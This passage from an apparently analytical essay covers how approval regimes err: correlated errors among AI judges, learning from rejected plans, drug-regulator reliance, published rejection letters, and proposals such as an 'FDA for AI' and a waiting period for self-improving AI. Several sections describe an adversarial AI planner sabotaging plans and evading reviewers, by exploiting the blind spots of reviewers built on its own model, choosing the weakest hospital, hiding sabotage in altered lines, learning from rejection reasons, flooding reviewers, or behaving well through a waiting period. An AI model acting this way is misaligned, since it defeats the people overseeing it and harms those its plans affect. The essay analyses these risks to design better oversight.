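All of these figures assume that reviewers err independently. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, two reviewers both approve a plan with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

When ρ is 0.39, requiring both reviewers to approve passes 70% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, compared with 64% and 4% when ρ is 0. Requiring only one approval passes 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, compared with 96% and 36%. When ρ is 1, the second reviewer adds nothing, and both rules pass 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones.

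The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who asked nine language models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with most of them. A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

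9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together.

Some of the pairs were ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people isn't always wrong. Several of the models are also old now. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten other AI judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Using models from different families, or giving them different styles of prompt, did not remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. An organisation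 that upgrades its AI reviewers may therefore get fewer mistakes from each one but less benefit from having several.

Extra reviewers can still help. Suppose for simplicity that three reviewers vote identically 39% of the time and independently otherwise. A majority vote then passes 86% of good plans and 14% of bad ones, about three-fifths of the gain from three fully independent reviewers. Adding people may also help more than adding another model, since by Kohli's measure the human labellers were worth between four and six independent votes.

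Mistakes that reviewers share are most dangerous when the planner looks for them. A planner built on the same model as its reviewers can guess what they will overlook by checking what it would overlook itself. Reviewers are harder to fool when they see different evidence than when they all read the same document. For example, one could read the plan, another could run its software on a test system, and a third could call the suppliers it mentions.

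### Finding out what rejected plans would have done

Reviewers need feedback to improve, but an approval regime usually gives them feedback only on the plans they approve. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, gave this difficulty its name. For example, a judge can learn whether a defendant would come back to court only by releasing them on bail.

The researcher Alexander D'Amour ran into the problem while advising a small-loan company that wanted to know whether an AI system would choose borrowers better than its loan officers. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the company had repayment records only for loans the officers had made. It could use those records to check whether the AI would prevent false approvals, but not whether it would prevent false rejections.

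One way is to compare reviewers who differ in strictness. Suppose an organisation assigns plans at random to two reviewers. Out of every 100 plans, the strict reviewer approves 50, of which 45 succeed, and the lenient reviewer approves 70, of which 56 succeed. If the lenient reviewer would approve everything the strict one does, then 11 of the 20 plans that only the lenient reviewer would approve succeed, or 55%. If a bad plan does as much harm as a good one does good, such plans are worth approving when more than 50% succeed, so the strict reviewer should be more lenient. If a bad plan does twice as much harm, the threshold rises to 67%, and the lenient reviewer should be stricter.

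This takes almost no extra effort, because reviewers already differ. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) makes a related point about people who screen job applicants. Their inconsistency lets an algorithm learn which rejected candidates might have done well, whereas an algorithm trained on perfectly consistent decisions would copy the screeners' prejudices. So training all reviewers to apply one standard would make it harder to learn which rejected plans might have succeeded.

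Real reviewers may disagree about which plans are good as well as how strict to be, in which case the 55% is only a rough guide. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) concludes that calculating the exact error rate requires assumptions that are too strong for most uses. D'Amour describes a method that gives a range instead. The range is narrower when a trial includes both a strict and a lenient group of reviewers than when it compares the AI with either group alone. This comparison doesn't show how the 30 plans that both reviewers reject would have turned out.

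Sometimes a rejected proposal goes ahead somewhere else. In 2014 the sociologist Kyle Siler and colleagues reported what happened to 1,008 papers submitted to three leading medical journals about ten years earlier. Those journals published 62 of them, and other journals published 757. Papers that reviewers liked better generally received more citations, but the three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers.

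That is close to what chance would produce. If editors had picked 62 of the 819 published papers at random, they would have missed all of the top 14 about one time in three. The result suggests that editors couldn't recognise the most influential papers, not that they were prejudiced against them. The editor of one of the journals pointed out that a good paper can be wrong for a particular journal. In ecology, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected papers received on average about 40% as many citations as a journal's median paper, so editors there seem to have sorted papers fairly well.

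Tracking what happens to rejected proposals elsewhere takes little effort and can reveal false rejections without causing new false approvals at home. But it works only if another organisation approves the same proposal. A drug refused in one country may be on sale in another, but a hospital's rejected plan for its own waiting list usually exists nowhere else. If the planner is adversarial, the other organisation also bears the harm. A good result there is weak evidence about the next plan, because the planner may have chosen a different target to sabotage.

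### Approving a few rejects at random

The most direct way to learn about rejected plans is to carry some of them out. Of the 1,000 plans in the earlier example, a single reviewer who approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones would reject 140 good ones and 240 bad ones. The organisation can't see that split, but if it carried out 15 randomly chosen rejects and 6 succeeded, it would estimate that 40% of all the rejected plans were good, close to the true 37%.

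An estimate from 15 plans is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 16% to 68%, so the 380 rejects could contain from about 60 to about 260 good plans. Narrowing the interval to within 10 points either way would take a sample of more than 90 plans.

With a threshold of two thirds, if only 40% of a group of plans are good, the group is worth rejecting unless somebody can tell the good plans from the bad. So even a true figure of 40% would not prove that the reviewer was too strict. The experiment measures the value of a better test, which would be worth up to 1,400 if it could pick out the 140 good plans. The organisation can also learn more from each trial by choosing mostly plans that the reviewer nearly approved, since a slightly looser threshold would let those through.

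The experiment deliberately causes some false approvals. If 6 of the 15 plans gain 10 and the other 9 lose 20, the net loss is 120. Restricting the experiment to plans with a tenth as much at stake would reduce the loss to 12, but reviewers may treat small plans differently, so the results may not apply to large ones.

Approving some rejected plans at random is risky if the planner is adversarial. Approving 15 of 380 gives each rejected plan a 4% chance of going ahead, which raises a sabotaged plan's overall chance of passing from, say, 30% to 33%. The planner can also make a dangerous plan look minor, so somebody else has to decide which plans are low-stakes, and the organisation should try those plans only where it can limit and undo the damage. It also has to check for more than the intended result, because a sabotaged schedule may still shorten the waiting list.

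### Borrowing another regulator's approval

A country can save time by relying on a competent regulator's earlier review of a drug. In January 2024, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) launched the International Recognition Procedure, under which it considers decisions by seven other regulators, including the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The MHRA still makes the final decision (Eglovitch 2024, *UK's MHRA approves first drug under international recognition procedure*).

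The easier cases take Route A, which has a 60-day limit. According to MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure*, a drug goes to the slower Route B if, for example, the other regulator gave it only conditional approval. Drugs approved by the EMA tend to go faster than those approved by the FDA because British requirements are closer to European ones, as the head of the scheme explained in Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure*.

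Precision for Medicine's *MHRA's International Recognition Procedure* reports official figures from August 2025, when up to 40% of British authorisations came through the scheme. Route A took 43 days on average and Route B took 89, against a target of 110. But *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure* found that the 456 applications the MHRA had decided by May 2025 covered only 25 active substances, and that new substances on Route B had taken an average of 184 days. The clock on Route B stops while a company answers questions, which may explain the difference.

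The MHRA's own full reviews have also become quick, with a median of 86 days for a new active substance in September 2026 against a target of 210, according to its performance data. That is only one month's figure, but it suggests that relying on another regulator's approval now saves about six weeks on Route A and almost nothing on Route B. The scheme could still encourage companies to apply to Britain earlier if the application is less work, and the MHRA can spend the time it saves on drugs that nobody else has reviewed. It approved more new drugs in 2025–26 than in the year before (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MHRA touts uptick in approvals in 2025-2026 annual report*), though the scheme may not be the reason.

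Reliance mainly reduces approval delay, but it can also import another regulator's false approval. A country that copied the FDA would have accepted aducanumab in 2021. The risk is greater when a company can choose which approval to rely on. If each of seven regulators independently approved 20% of bad drugs, and a company applied to all of them, a bad drug would have a 79% chance of getting at least one approval. The true figure would be lower because real regulators share evidence and make some of the same mistakes. The MHRA's own check should also stop some of the bad drugs that other regulators approve.

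New Zealand has legislated for a more cautious version, the "rule of two", which lets a company use the fast route only after two recognised foreign regulators have approved its drug. If those regulators had been the FDA and the EMA, the rule would have kept aducanumab off the fast route, because the EMA's experts recommended refusing it. But patients have to wait for the slower of the two approvals.

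Hospitals could accept one another's approvals of AI-written plans in the same way. This would work well for an identical plan that had already run somewhere else for a year. It would be dangerous for a plan that had been approved but never run, because an adversarial planner could send its plan first to the hospital with the weakest reviewers. It could also alter a few lines for each new hospital and put the sabotage in those lines.

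### Publishing the reasons for rejection

When the FDA turns down a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why. For decades it kept these letters confidential, so other companies could repeat the same mistakes and outsiders could not judge whether the refusals were reasonable. In July 2025 the agency published more than 200 of them, for drugs it had later approved. That September it added 89 letters from applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to release new ones promptly.

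Companies had not been disclosing most of the FDA's reasons themselves. In 2015 Peter Lurie and other FDA researchers compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned only 14% of the reasons the FDA had given, and for 11 of the letters the company issued no press release.

Publishing the FDA's refusal letters could reduce both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. A company that reads why a rival's drug was refused can run a better trial, so a good drug is less likely to be refused for poor evidence. Patients' groups can challenge a refusal that rests on a weak reason, and doctors and investors learn about dangers that a company would rather not disclose. But the FDA has to remove trade secrets from each letter, which takes staff time. A reviewer who expects critics to read a letter may also write more defensively, or avoid a justified refusal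 that would be unpopular. Nobody has yet measured whether publication has changed how many good drugs are approved.

Publishing the reasons for rejections can do more harm than good when the planner is adversarial. A drug company that learns why its trial was inadequate still has to run a better one, and the drug may fail it. An adversarial planner only has to rewrite the line that gave its sabotage away, and it can learn from other planners' rejection letters as well as its own. An organisation can keep some of the benefit by giving detailed reasons to auditors, who check whether the rejections are sound, and telling the planner only that the plan failed.

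### An "FDA for AI"

In May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new AI models before release. The Washington Examiner's editorial-page article *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* objected that requiring approval had held back promising medicines and would do the same to promising uses of AI.

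The White House soon ruled out a new agency. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said nobody there wanted a "giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs" (The Star, *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says*, 2026). On 21 May, President Trump postponed an order on AI and cybersecurity on the afternoon he was due to sign it (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). In July, the outgoing AI adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "There will not be an FDA for AI," and argued that a company shouldn't need a team of lawyers to release a model.

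But weeks before Krishnan spoke, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of its Mythos model and had paused the launch of a new OpenAI model, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*. Blocking models case by case avoids the paperwork that Krishnan disliked and lets most releases go ahead without delay. However, it leaves AI companies without two protections that drug companies have, a published standard to meet and a date by which they can expect an answer.

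### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

A delay does less harm if everyone knows when it will end. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed such a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as one of five principles for a law on the most advanced AI (Amodei, 2026). Amodei, who opposes a general pause, would require a company that had trained a much more capable model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the next one. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from building ever more capable successors faster than people can check them.

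Amodei is familiar with the argument about lives lost to delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from that September, he wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The waiting period partly addresses this concern because it restricts only one use of a model. Hospitals and drug researchers could use the model during the wait if the company had released it. The losses would come later, from slower progress towards its successors.

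Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, models the effect of applying a wait of 60 to 90 days to every improvement from January 2027. He estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, but stresses that both figures are very uncertain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants a far longer delay.

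Suppose superintelligence also came two months later, and would have prevented every death. About 10 million people, or 0.13% of the world's population, would die in the meantime. Counting only people now alive, the wait would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.13 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but waiting reduces risk only if somebody uses the time to find and fix problems.

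Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company can still use a new model for safety and security research during the 14 days, and it has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic continues it, and the six-week postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Häggström, who criticised Bostrom's analysis, thinks 14 days is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

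Others think Amodei is asking for too much. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning the use of regulation by a company to protect itself from competitors. In October David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. According to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

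Anthropic would gain if the rules burdened its smaller rivals more. Large drug companies get faster approvals, partly because the FDA knows them well. A start-up that can't afford the paperwork may never build its model, which is a false rejection that nobody records. But Anthropic's motives don't settle whether a waiting period is a good idea. Congress could easily meet Sacks's objection to the fixed limit by defining the frontier relative to the most capable models of the day, so that a start-up would not fall under the rules merely because computing had become cheaper.

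A fixed wait can produce false approvals if permission becomes automatic when it ends, as it did under American drug law before 1962. An adversarial planner could exploit such a rule by submitting more plans than anyone could read in time. Amodei's proposal partly protects against this by letting an agency extend the wait substantially. But the wait might then not stay short, as drug companies found after 1962.

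A deceptive model could also behave well for 90 days. Waiting longer would not catch it unless evaluators could see something the model could not control, so two of Amodei's other principles matter more. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test each frontier model, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. They could look at how a company trained its model and read records of what the model did when it had no reason to think anyone was testing it. That would make review better, not just stricter, but companies would have to trust outsiders with their secrets, and there may be too few qualified evaluators.
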